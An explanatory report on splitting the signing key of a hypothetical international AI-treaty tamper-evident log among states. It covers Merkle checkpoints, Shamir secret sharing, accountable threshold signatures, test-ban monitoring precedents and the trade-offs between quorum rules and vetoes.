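# Threshold signatures and multi-party key ceremonies for treaty log signing keys

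## Log checkpoints and the case for splitting the signing key

A tamper-evident log is a list of records structured to expose any later change. States that agreed to limit AI development could use one to record facts they want to check about each other, such as which large training runs each state declared and who approved them. For example, the draft rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require coalition authorities to approve and monitor every run between 10²² and 10²⁴. The log could record those approvals, and the United States and China would both have to trust that record.

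No AI treaty log exists. If states built one, a log operator would run the servers and periodically put forward a checkpoint, which is a short signed statement containing the number of entries in the log and a hash, a single number computed from their contents. Everyone would rely on the checkpoints, so whoever held the signing key would have considerable power over everyone else. Threshold cryptography can divide that key among several states so that none can sign alone. Evidence on how well this might work has to come from the mathematics, earlier treaty monitoring systems, and working arrangements such as the ceremony that protects the root key of the internet's domain name system.

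### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. For the hash functions now in standard use, nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same hash. A state that has kept only a document's hash can therefore check, years later, whether a document it is given is the original.

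A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers: a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. To sign a message, the owner's computer feeds the message and the private key into a signing algorithm. Anyone can check the signature by feeding the message, the signature and the public key into a second algorithm, which returns valid or invalid. A signature made for one message is invalid for any other.

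A valid signature shows that someone able to use the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not that their content is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with one another, asks each participant to sign the record of its own agents' actions, but notes that this "does not prove the action happened". Signing only commits the participant to the record's accuracy.

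A private key is a number, so a thief who copies it can sign as well as the owner can. Careful owners keep theirs in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores the key and signs messages without releasing it. Many models erase their keys if someone opens the case. An HSM is a good defence against theft, but the main worry between rival states is misuse by the owner, which an HSM can't prevent because it signs whatever an authorised user submits.

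### From a list of records to a checkpoint

Most tamper-evident logs use a Merkle tree. In a log with eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. Repeating this gives two, then a single hash called the root. If someone alters entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash on the path up to the root, so the 32-byte root is enough to detect a change to any entry.

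The tree also makes entries quick to check. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the checker three hashes: the one for entry 4, the one covering entries 1 and 2, and the one covering entries 5 to 8. The checker combines these with entry 3 and checks whether the result matches the root. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026), which applies such logs to the actions of AI agents, cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a 3 KB proof sufficed for a log of 80 million events. A consistency proof works similarly. It shows that an earlier log of 1,000 entries matches the first 1,000 entries of today's log of 1,200, which means the operator has only added entries to the end.

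A checkpoint is a signed statement of a log's size and root hash, and usually its name. The closest widely used equivalent is the "signed tree head" in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A state that kept Monday's checkpoint can ask on Friday for a consistency proof between that checkpoint and the current one. If the operator has changed an old entry since Monday, it cannot produce the proof, and the state has two signed checkpoints that contradict each other.

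This only works if the parties compare what they have received. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes an audit log for AI decisions with "no public service, gossip, witness, or revocation protocol" ("gossip" here means that readers swap checkpoints). The paper therefore presents the log as a local evidence mechanism, which would not be enough for a treaty log.

### What a single key holder could do

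If the state that hosts the log holds the whole signing key, it could delete an embarrassing training run from March, rebuild the tree and sign a new checkpoint. A state with an old checkpoint on file would catch this, but one that joined the agreement in June might not have an old checkpoint to compare with the new one.

It could also keep two versions of the log and show one to Beijing and the other to Delhi. Each version would be append-only and pass every proof, so the deception would last until Beijing and Delhi compared checkpoints. Or it could stop signing, perhaps during a dispute, and nobody would have a signed commitment to any new entry.

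If five holders share the key under a 4-of-5 rule, any four can sign but three cannot. To get a rewritten history signed, the host then needs three other holders to cooperate. They will refuse if each of them keeps the last checkpoint it signed and demands a consistency proof before signing the next. If they sign whatever the operator sends them, the four extra machines add almost no protection.

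Under a 4-of-5 threshold, the same record-checking also prevents the host from getting two versions of the log signed. Any two groups of four holders have at least three members in common. Even if the host is one of those three, two honest holders would have to sign both versions, and they would refuse because their own records would show the conflict. A 3-of-5 threshold gives much less protection, because two groups may have only one member in common. If that member is the host, it can take one version to two of the other holders and a different version to the remaining two, and all four will sign in good faith.

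Splitting the key gives less protection against a refusal to sign. Under a 4-of-5 threshold, one state can no longer halt the log alone, but any two can together, and such a pair is called a blocking group. If the treaty required all five signatures, any state could halt the log alone, which is worse than relying on a single key holder. However the parties divide the key, the log operator can still stop proposing checkpoints.

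No number of honest signers can make a false entry true. If a state ran 10,000 chips and logged 1,000, the checkpoint preserves the figure of 1,000. The state cannot quietly revise that number once inspectors start asking questions, but somebody still has to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often stand in for technical methods that are not yet feasible. A log with a split key would need such inspections to check its entries and to find omissions, because a signature cannot cover a record that nobody entered.

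### How to split a secret number

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several holders. It is better than the obvious method of giving each holder some of the digits, because that leaves each holder with less of the key to guess. Shamir's method relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line.

Here is a small example for three holders, any two of whom should be able to recover the secret. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that after each step one keeps only the remainder on division by 101. The secret is 42. A dealer picks a random slope, in this case 17, and so has the line

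f(x) = 42 + 17x.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Holder 1 gets the height at x = 1, which is 59. Holder 2 gets 76 and holder 3 gets 93. (A fourth holder would get 110, which wraps round to 9.)

Suppose holders 1 and 3 want the secret back. In ordinary arithmetic, a line's height at 0 is 3/2 times its height at 1, minus 1/2 times its height at 3. Modulo 101 there are whole numbers that do the work of these fractions. Twice 52 is 104, which leaves remainder 3, so 52 acts as 3/2. Twice 50 is 100, which is one short of 101, so 50 acts as −1/2. With these weights the two holders compute

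52 × 59 + 50 × 93 = 3,068 + 4,650 = 7,718 = 76 × 101 + 42,

and the remainder is 42. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so everyone can know them in advance.

Holder 1 learns nothing about the secret from 59 alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 59. If the secret were 43, the slope would be 16, and if it were 100, the slope would be 60. Each of the 101 possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, with every value equally likely. The share therefore makes no secret more likely than it was before, and a faster computer, even a quantum one, would not help.

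For a general t-of-n rule, the dealer replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree t − 1. Any t points determine the polynomial, but t − 1 points give no information about its value at zero. The 4-of-5 rule needs a cubic. Real systems also use a far larger prime than 101, typically one with more than seventy digits.

Shamir's method alone is not enough for rival states, because a single machine has the whole key, and could copy it, both when the dealer splits it and when the holders pool their shares to sign. Distributed key generation removes the dealer, and threshold signing lets the holders produce a signature without reassembling the key. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite cryptographers to submit schemes of both kinds to the US standards agency NIST. The outputs must be interchangeable with those of the ordinary, undivided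 algorithm, so a state that checks a checkpoint would need only one public key and ordinary software. NIST is using the call to gather reference material, and any standard would come later.

### Proposals for AI agreements in 2025 and 2026

Governments have not yet reached the stage of keeping shared logs, and what the United States and China have planned is closer to a hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two countries would begin talks by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they planned to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents.

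Researchers have gone further, but they have written more about making records than about who should sign them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe AI chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, and warn that many of the technologies they survey do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. They do suggest requiring several parties to approve an action, but they mean enforcement measures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to gather raw evidence of how a cluster of chips is used, so that others can compare it with what the owner declared.

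The closest thing to a treaty log is probably the hypothetical US-China agreement that Daley (2026) uses as a test case in *Proving the Negative*. Laboratories and cloud providers would have to generate tamper-evident records of large training runs, and a jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories. Daley does not say who would hold a signing key, but does point out that a series of harmless-looking reports can reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments. Checkpoints have the same problem. Each one includes the log's size, so frequent checkpoints would show every reader how fast the log is growing.

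The most detailed proposals for signing by several states are in work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are proposed additions to AI chips that combine a processor, which checks whether the chip's use complies with agreed rules, with an enclosure that guards against tampering. The papers propose that a quorum sign any update to those rules. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest requiring approval from k of n parties and give pseudocode for the check. The device hashes the new firmware, ignores signatures from unrecognized parties and repeat signatures from the same party, verifies the rest one by one, and accepts the update when the count reaches k. Each party has its own complete key, so the device counts separate signatures and the scheme uses no key shares.

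In a companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) look at how states might use such a rule and encounter a version of the double history. In their scheme, every major state or bloc signs each change of rules, but some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the existing rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. If that fraction is small, a state could publicly sign a stricter set of rules and secretly sign an extension of the old set for use in its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that newer rules exist. One possible remedy they suggest is to lock each state's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting things. They leave the details to later research, but such a device would suit the holder of a checkpoint key at least as well, since a log's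 size already supplies the numbering.

All of this concerns firmware. A related idea is to require several governments to sign before a large training run can start. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) collects three proposals for this, rates the mechanism "speculative" and states that "No prototype exists". Ansari also lists open questions, including how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not respond.

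## Three ways to require several states to sign

In the flexHEG proposals, each party has its own complete key, and the chip counts signatures. Five states that wanted a 4-of-5 rule for their log could copy that arrangement, hold shares of a single key, or leave one whole key in a machine that signs only when officials from four of the states authorise it. All three would satisfy a treaty clause requiring any four parties to sign, but the states would have to trust different things in each.

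### One rule, three arrangements

With separate signatures, the log operator sends a proposed checkpoint to all five holders. Each makes its own checks and signs with its own private key, and the operator publishes the checkpoint with the signatures that come back. A verifier checks each signature against a list of the five public keys and accepts the checkpoint if at least four different holders have signed. The holders don't have to be online at the same time or use the same equipment. One could buy its HSM from an American company and another from a Chinese one, so a flaw in either product would expose only some of the keys. Verifiers have more to do, though, because each needs the current list and software that applies the quorum rule correctly. If the software counted one state's signature twice, three states would be enough to get a checkpoint accepted.

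If Brazil replaces Japan as a member, every verifier has to get a new list and confirm that it is genuine, for instance by checking that four holders on the old list signed it. Verifiers also have to keep the old list, since a checkpoint from before the change may have Japan's signature and can't have Brazil's.

With a threshold signature, each holder uses its key share to compute a partial signature, usually after exchanging some messages with the others. A computer called the combiner collects the partial signatures and merges four of them into one ordinary-looking signature. The verifier checks that signature against one public key and doesn't need any information about quorums. If the holders generated the key jointly, no machine ever has the whole key. When the members change, the holders can reshare the key without changing the public key, so verifiers don't have to do anything. However,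 any four of the original five holders who kept their old shares could still produce valid signatures. To prevent this, at least two of the five have to erase their old shares, and they can't easily prove that they have done so.

Under an approval rule, the counting happens inside a machine. Four officials insert smart cards or log in, and the machine confirms that there are enough of them and signs with a whole key that it holds. The root of the domain name system works roughly this way. The verifier again checks one signature against one public key, and changing members is simple because an administrator cancels one state's card and issues another. But anyone who extracts the key, or alters the software that counts the approvals, can sign without approvals. An HSM makes both hard, but the machine still has to be in some country's territory, where the local government could seize it or cut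 off its power.

| | Separate signatures | Threshold signature | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the states contribute | Full signatures from their own keys | Partial signatures from their key shares | Authorisations, for example by smart card |
| Where a whole key exists | Each holder has one, but no single key is enough | Nowhere, if the holders generated it jointly | In one machine and its backups |
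| What the verifier checks | Signatures from at least four different holders on a list | One signature against one public key | One signature against one public key |
| Who can see which states took part | Everyone | The combiner, and often the signers | Whoever can read the machine's records |
| What a change of members involves | A new list for every verifier | Resharing, with the same public key | New cards or logins, with the same public key |

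The verifier does the same thing in the last two columns, so a state that receives a valid signature can't tell whether four governments cooperated, one machine signed after a proper vote, or somebody signed with a copy of the whole key made when it was created. To rule out the last possibility, the state has to know how the key was created. Separate signatures make this easier, because a state can generate its own key at home and doesn't need to watch its rivals generate theirs.

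### Sensors that neither side trusted

This problem arose in treaty monitoring decades before anyone proposed a treaty on AI. Suppose two nuclear powers agree to stop testing, and one of them (the monitor) places seismometers on the territory of the other (the host). The monitor worries that the host will alter the readings before they reach it. The host worries that if only the monitor controls the key that authenticates the readings, the monitor can fabricate readings of an explosion and accuse the host of a test. An outside government would have no way to tell which of them was lying.

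Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on this for nearly two decades. Simmons (1988) described the result, a chain of two or more private authentication channels, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. Each participant contributes one channel and needs to trust only that one. If the host and the monitor each have a channel in the instrument, neither can forge data alone, whether the host wants to hide an explosion or the monitor wants to fake one.

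Simmons lists several guarantees for the scheme. Nobody can produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties collude, and none of the data has to be secret from any participant, so the host can read everything that leaves its territory. Third parties, such as arbiters, can also verify that the data are authentic. No party can weaken the others' confidence by acting alone. For example, a host that has carried out a test might publish its own key and claim that anyone could have made the incriminating record. The monitor can still rely on the record because its own channel also authenticated it, and so can an arbiter who has a third channel in the chain.

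The guarantees protect only against tampering with data. Simmons assumes that a working data acquisition system already exists, just as anyone relying on a signed checkpoint assumes that somebody has counted the chips. The guarantees also require, in effect, unanimity, since a reading has to pass through every channel. Unanimity causes little trouble in a sealed instrument, which authenticates each reading automatically, but among governments it lets any one of them halt the log. Simmons also studied rules that require only some of the parties, which suit a treaty log better.

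The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, turned a problem between two rivals into one involving many parties. Its monitoring network has 337 stations, which send data to a centre in Vienna and on to national data centres. Authentication with a secret key shared by sender and checker is poorly suited to this network, because anyone who could check a reading could also forge one. Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, therefore recommended public-key methods, which require no secret for checking.

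That left open who would vouch for the stations' public keys. A second Sandia paper, Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, advised distributing trust in key management among several parties and involving two people in producing each bulletin of detected events. Draelos also noted that the parties still had to agree on which attacks they feared (a threat model) and whom they would rely on (a trust model). Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* proposed a full public-key system that distributed trust in ways similar to those then common in industry.

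### An organisation that studied threshold cryptography and rejected it

The most detailed public account of states making this choice is *Experiences of Establishing Trust in a Distributed System*, a case study by Crawford and Chadwick (2004). It describes an unnamed organisation that monitored the environment worldwide for signs that one country was producing contaminants that could harm its neighbours. In early 1999 the organisation began building a system to authenticate data from its stations. The member states distrusted one another, and none would let the organisation judge on its behalf whether the data were true. The designers adopted the principle that no part of the trust infrastructure should depend on a single individual.

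The designers first looked at how international banks had handled similar problems. One model was Identrus, a company that eight American and European banks founded in 1999 to authenticate transactions among them. CertCo, an Identrus participant, had developed threshold cryptography with IBM. The designers considered using it at the monitoring stations, where equipment signs the data at the source, but found that it would complicate operations significantly. They then considered it for the certificate authority, which issues signed statements, called certificates, that a particular public key belongs to a particular station. Anyone who could forge a certificate could pass off invented data as a station's own, so it made sense to split the power to sign one.

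Crawford and Chadwick give several reasons why the designers decided against a threshold scheme here as well. The first was security, because in 1996 the cryptographer Langford had published attacks on some of the schemes then in use. In one, colluding participants could obtain a forged signature without the others noticing, which effectively reduced the number of participants required to two, whatever the threshold was. In another, a dishonest participant could manipulate key generation to learn the whole private key. Langford concluded that schemes without a trusted centre to generate keys were more complicated and so more open to manipulation. This applied to the states, whose main difficulty was that they had no such centre.

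The choice of algorithm was also a problem. Many governments were then worried about the export of encryption technology. RSA, the best-known public-key method, can encrypt messages as well as sign them, and the member states didn't want an organisation that represented them to spread it around the world. Several preferred DSA, the US government's signature algorithm, because in principle it could only sign. But in 1997 another cryptographer, Desmedt, had written that nobody had yet presented a practical threshold version of DSA. The designers briefly considered using another type of threshold signature for the certificates and DSA for the stations, but dropped the idea, partly because they expected mixing algorithms to cause trouble.

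So they wrote the m-of-n rule into the procedure for approving certificates (m is the number of approvals required, called t elsewhere in this report). They bought the software from Baltimore Technologies, partly because it could require several people to approve a request. To equip a station, a team travelled there and generated a key pair. If satisfied with the process, the team members sent the public key to a key management centre in messages they had signed themselves. At the centre, authorised operators checked those signatures and looked for other evidence that the team members really had been at the site. Once m of the n operators had approved, the certificate authority signed the certificate with its own key. Because the rule governed only approval, a person who took over the certificate authority's server could have signed certificates without the operators.

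The designers knew they were relying on more than the approvals. They required several people for access to sensitive components and planned to keep backups of key material in several places. The network also gave some protection, because faked data from one station would probably not match the data from neighbouring stations, and might not match data from other kinds of instrument. Crawford and Chadwick conclude that the system depended on this existing spread of people, stations and countries, and that authentication could not create trust without it. A treaty log would have less redundancy. It has one current checkpoint, and there is nothing to check a forged one against unless the states keep their own copies and compare them.

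When the authors wrote, between a quarter and a third of the stations were sending signed data. The signatures verified, and the authors call the system a qualified success, but users complained. Interviews suggested that people who understood the system thought it worked but disliked the procedures, the load on their computers and the cumbersome software. Those who did not understand it thought the burden too great for the benefit. This evidence is thin, since formal surveys were still under way and one of the two authors had trained the staff and users. The complaints still seem relevant to a treaty log, because most of them concern getting many people to follow a careful procedure, and splitting the key mathematically would not have removed that work.

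The designers had also not fully settled how to replace keys. Station keys were to last at least five years. In the preliminary plan, a station would create a new key pair only after receiving a command signed by a minimum number of authorised people, and it would use its old key to countersign the request for a new certificate. If the station could not keep the old key until it received the new certificate, nobody could authenticate its data in the meantime. The designers had not yet built the check that more than one person had issued a command.

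### The test-ban network today

The unnamed organisation was probably the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), although Crawford and Chadwick do not confirm this. They describe instruments that measure compounds in the atmosphere and vibrations in the earth and oceans, which matches the test-ban network well. They report using S/MIME, a standard for signed email, and *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations*, a Sandia paper, mentions a proposal to use the same standard at test-ban stations. Baltimore's certificate software was called UniCERT, according to Silicon Republic's *Baltimore in US e-government breakthrough* (2003). CTBTO's *Public Key Infrastructure Replacement, Migration, and managed Support Services* (2026) is a call for bids for a new system to take over certificates issued by UniCERT. This evidence is not conclusive, because S/MIME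 was in common use and Baltimore had other customers.

The test-ban monitoring network still relies on a certificate authority. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes stations that generate their keys inside a security token and send the public keys to the authority. The centre in Vienna does not use data whose signatures fail verification to detect events. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still teaching station operators to generate key pairs and request certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

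CTBTO's call for bids sets a deadline of 31 October 2026 for the replacement system, with outside support until the end of 2031. Goods, services and any subcontractors must come from states that have signed the treaty. This rule matters more when everyone depends on one machine. If five states each signed separately, they would not have to agree on a supplier. Companies can see the technical requirements only after signing a non-disclosure agreement, so outsiders can't tell how many people have to approve a certificate.

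The technical objections from 1999 have mostly lapsed, because cryptographers have since published practical threshold versions of DSA's elliptic-curve successor. The operational objection at the stations still partly applies, because coordinating several signers is harder the more often they have to sign. A panel of officials can approve certificates that last for years, but it can't sensibly meet for every checkpoint if the log issues one an hour. In that case each state would need a computer that tests the consistency proof and signs automatically, and officials would step in when something failed.

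### Finding out who signed

Suppose India discovers two valid checkpoints for the same log, with the same size but different root hashes. The two checkpoints record different histories. If the states use separate signatures under a 4-of-5 rule, at least three states must have signed both checkpoints with their own keys, and India can show the conflicting signatures to anyone. With a plain threshold signature, India can prove that enough shares went into each checkpoint but not whose they were. All five states can deny involvement, and a state that refused to take part can't prove it.

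Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022), call the two types accountable and private. They describe separate signatures as the "trivial" accountable scheme and note that it is widely used, for example in Bitcoin. They illustrate the use of accountability with a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer, since after a fraud the bank will want to know which three did. For privacy, they give the example of a company that has split its web server's key among several machines and doesn't want attackers to learn how many they need to break into, or which ones are online.

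A treaty would probably state its quorum rule openly, so hiding the threshold would achieve nothing. The states might still have a diplomatic reason to hide which of them signed. Separate signatures make this public at every checkpoint, and if China's is missing from one, other governments will wonder whether a machine has failed or China is protesting. A threshold signature lets a state miss a checkpoint without attracting comment. However, it also hides which states signed two conflicting versions of the log, which seems worse than having to answer some awkward questions.

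The holders could reduce that drawback by keeping signed records of who took part in each session. Suppose the host and two allies sign both histories, and trick India into completing one and Brazil into completing the other. India and Brazil can then compare records and identify the three states that worked with both of them. But if the host has three allies, those four can produce both histories without any other state, and Brazil has no record to show that it didn't take part. Boneh and Komlo raise a similar objection to letting the combiner keep a list of signers, because signers who collude with the combiner can leave themselves off it.

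Their own scheme hides the signers' names inside the signature. The signers first produce an accountable signature, which could be as simple as four separate signatures. The combiner encrypts it and attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the encrypted contents are a valid signature from enough holders without revealing which holders signed. The full version needs further protections, including a signature by the combiner. The public checks the proof. In a dispute, a tracer with a tracing key decrypts the contents and reads the names. Fewer than t holders can't produce a valid signature, and even a dishonest group of t or more can't produce one that implicates an honest holder.

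Boneh and Komlo suggest giving the tracing key to a trusted party, or splitting it among several parties. If the same five states shared it, four that had colluded could also refuse to trace, so an outside body such as an arbitration court would be a safer choice. The combiner also learns who signed each time. If the log operator did this job, only the host state could see every refusal. A dishonest combiner could expose the signers but could not forge a signature.

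Later papers try to reduce this dependence. In *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) criticise the original design as centralised and too reliant on an honest combiner and tracer, and propose a decentralised version. The tracer can also look up signers whenever it likes, and *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* addresses this by adding witnesses to the tracing. This weakness would be a concern between rival states, since a government with secret access to the tracing key could find out who had been refusing to sign.

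Even a perfect trace identifies only keys, not the people who used them. A state whose key or share signed both histories could say that a defector or a hacker had used it, and the trace couldn't disprove that. The treaty would need a rule that each state is responsible for whatever its key or share signs unless it has already reported a theft. With that rule, separate signatures are probably the better choice for a small group of states that don't mind being seen to sign. They identify the signers without relying on a trusted tracer, and the verifier needs only ordinary signature software and a check that four states have signed.

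## Choosing the quorum

The states must agree on which groups of holders may sign, whether the scheme counts separate signatures or combines key shares. The simplest quorum rule is t-of-n, and three numbers describe most of its effects.

Any t holders can sign whatever they like, so signing a false checkpoint requires t dishonest or careless holders. Stopping the log requires a blocking group of n − t + 1 holders.

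Signing two conflicting checkpoints takes 2t signatures, t for each. If each of the n holders signed only once, there would be at most n signatures, so at least 2t − n holders must have signed both. When t is half of n or less, two groups with no member in common could sign conflicting checkpoints in good faith. *Mathematical Analysis and Algorithms for Federated Byzantine Agreement Systems* (2019) rules this out by requiring groups larger than half the membership.

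| Rule | Holders needed to sign a false checkpoint | Holders needed to stop the log | Holders who must sign both of two conflicting checkpoints | Chance of a quorum if each holder is present 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 97.7% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 77.4% |
| 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 99.6% |

The second and third columns always add up to n + 1, so with a fixed set of holders, the states can make forgery harder only by making the log easier to stop. Adding holders eases this trade-off. The 5-of-7 rule is at least as good as 4-of-5 in every column, but it needs two more states that the others will accept and that don't simply follow one of them.

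### Planning for holders who cheat or vanish

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computer systems usually start by deciding how many failures they want to survive. Suppose up to f holders may misbehave, and nobody knows whether they will sign two histories or stop answering. If f holders vanish, the rest must still be able to sign, so

n − f ≥ t.

If f holders cheat, they must not be able to get two conflicting checkpoints signed. Any two signing groups therefore need at least one honest member in common:

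2t − n ≥ f + 1.

The first condition limits t to at most n − f. Substituting t = n − f into the second gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 holders, the only t that meets both conditions is 2f + 1. The states therefore need 3-of-4 to tolerate one bad holder and 5-of-7 to tolerate two.

Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, found the same limit for data that carry a digital signature ("Byzantine" failures may include deliberate deceit). Without signatures, the minimum rises to 4f + 1, because a dishonest server can then alter the data as well as withhold them. For other numbers of holders, their formula sets t at (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. If one of five holders is dishonest, the formula gives 3.5, so the quorum is 4-of-5. The 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 rule is still the most widely used in this kind of system, according to Gnan, Kapitza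 and Berger (2026), in *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*.

Adding a fifth holder and moving from 3-of-4 to 4-of-5 makes cheating harder, because getting two histories signed then takes three bad holders instead of two. It doesn't help the log keep signing, since either quorum can still sign with one bad holder but not necessarily with two.

A treaty log can also be a little less strict than these systems, which usually act on a decision as soon as a quorum approves it. States that regularly swap checkpoints will find a conflict soon after it appears. If they worry more about a stopped log than a short-lived deception, they could reasonably accept a smaller overlap than the formula requires.

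### Absences and alliances

The last column of the table assumes that each of five holders is present 95% of the time, independently of the others. All five are present with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.38%. Exactly four are present with probability 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 20.36%, because any of the five could be absent. Exactly three are present with probability 10 × 0.95³ × 0.05², or 2.14%. Adding these up shows that signing is possible 77.4% of the time under 5-of-5, 97.7% under 4-of-5 and 99.9% under 3-of-5. A log that issued a checkpoint every hour would miss about 10 a year under 3-of-5, about 200 under 4-of-5 and nearly 2,000 under 5-of-5.

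It is reasonable to treat absences as independent when they come from broken computers, but not when governments stay away. Suppose two of the five states are allies that are always absent together, and that the pair is present 95% of the time. Under 4-of-5, the log can sign only when the pair and at least two of the other three holders are present. That happens 94.3% of the time, so the log fails more than twice as often as it would if absences were independent. The outages would also be long, because allies would probably walk out over a dispute and stay out until it ended.

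Alliances can also make cheating easier. According to the table, it takes three holders to get two histories signed under 4-of-5, but one government can do it alone if three of the five states follow its orders.

Malkhi and Reiter list the groups of servers that might fail together, such as those in the same administrative domain or those with identical hardware and software. If the groups don't overlap, each can count as a single holder. Seven states in four blocs could require signatures from three of the blocs, and this arrangement would survive the failure of any one bloc.

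By the same formula as before, the log needs at least four blocs to survive the loss or treachery of any one. A world divided into an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and a united group of neutrals has only three. If all three must sign, any one of them can halt the log. If two are enough, any one of them can sign one history with the second bloc and a different history with the third. No threshold avoids both problems, so neutral states are much more useful if they are independent of one another as well as of the rivals.

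### The veto dilemma

A government asked to rely on the log will probably want a guarantee that nobody can sign a checkpoint without its consent. If the treaty gives state A that guarantee, every quorum must include A, because a quorum without A could sign without its consent. A can therefore stop the log on its own by refusing to sign.

Conversely, if A can't stop the log alone, the other holders include a quorum that can sign a checkpoint A objects to. The proof depends only on which groups may sign, so it applies equally to separate signatures, threshold signatures and approval rules, and better cryptography can't avoid this result.

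If two rivals, A and B, share the key with three neutral states, C, D and E, a 4-of-5 threshold gives five smallest quorums, each leaving out one state. A can't halt the log alone, and B can get a checkpoint signed over A's objection only if all three neutral states agree.

If the rule changes to "both rivals and two neutrals", the smallest quorums still have four members, but only three of the original five remain, each leaving out one neutral. The log can no longer sign without both rivals, so either rival can halt it alone. The two excluded quorums, BCDE and ACDE, could have signed over a rival's objection, but they could also have kept the log running after a rival walked out. If each state is present 95% of the time, the change reduces the share of time the log can sign from 97.7% to 89.6%.

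The veto makes forgery harder. Under either rule, at least three states would have to sign two conflicting checkpoints, but the veto rule requires both rivals to be among them, and they are the least likely pair to conspire. Even so, 4-of-5 seems the better choice if the neutrals are independent. A state that loses a vote still has its own copy of the log and can publish its objection, whereas if the log stops, nobody has a current record. The treaty would also have to specify what happens after a refusal, which a later section covers.

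### Rules that do more than count

Under a t-of-n rule, all holders are interchangeable. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, a 1989 conference paper, Simmons explained why armies, banks and treaties often need a different rule. He called any rule that specifies which groups may act a "concurrence scheme". Ideally, any group not allowed to act should know no more about the secret than an outsider does.

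In a multilevel scheme, a senior officer can stand in for a junior one. For example, launching a tactical missile might require two colonels or three majors. One colonel and two majors should then also be able to launch it, because the colonel outranks the missing major. Separate threshold schemes for each rank would not allow this, so shares from different ranks must work in combination.

In a multiparty scheme for nations, no nation can substitute for another. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) gives the example of a treaty under which an action requires two members of a Russian team and two of an American team, so ten Russians and one American would not be enough.

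The toy secret from Shamir's method, 42 modulo 101, shows one way to do this. The American half is a random number, say 73. The Russian half must then be 70, because 73 + 70 = 143, which leaves remainder 42 when divided by 101. Each nation splits its half among its officials with a straight line, as before, so that any two of them can recover it. All the Americans together can learn only 73, which leaves every secret from 0 to 100 equally likely. With a real signing key, nobody should know both halves, so the two nations would have to generate them jointly. In Simmons's own construction, which is geometric, each official has a point on a national line, and the two lines together determine a space that meets a publicly known line at the secret point.

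The two-person team protects a nation if one of its own officials is bribed or careless, but it doesn't protect the other nation, because a government can give orders to both members of its team. Simmons therefore expected each nation to choose its own internal arrangement, and a log treaty could also leave that choice to the states.

Simmons also extended the scheme to a third team, from the United Nations, with any two of the three teams able to act, so neither superpower has a veto. This works well for an action that happens once, but if a log used the same 2-of-3 rule, the UN team could sign one history with the Americans and a different one with the Russians.

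The 1989 paper is mainly about shares that do nothing until someone activates them. Twelve officers at a missile battery receive shares in peacetime, and pooling all twelve reveals nothing about the launch code. Once their commander sends one more piece of information, any two of them can launch. The parties to a log could prepare a reserve 3-of-5 rule in the same way and give the missing piece to an international court. The court couldn't sign anything by itself, but it could veto use of the reserve by withholding that piece.

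### Weights and the Security Council

Another option is to give some states more votes. Suppose each rival has two votes, each neutral has one, and a checkpoint needs six of the seven. Both rivals and two neutrals have enough votes, but one rival and all three neutrals have only five. This is equivalent to the rule "both rivals and two neutrals", so each rival has a veto even though the rule doesn't mention one. A state has a veto whenever everyone else's votes add up to less than the quota, and negotiators should check for this before they agree to a table of weights.

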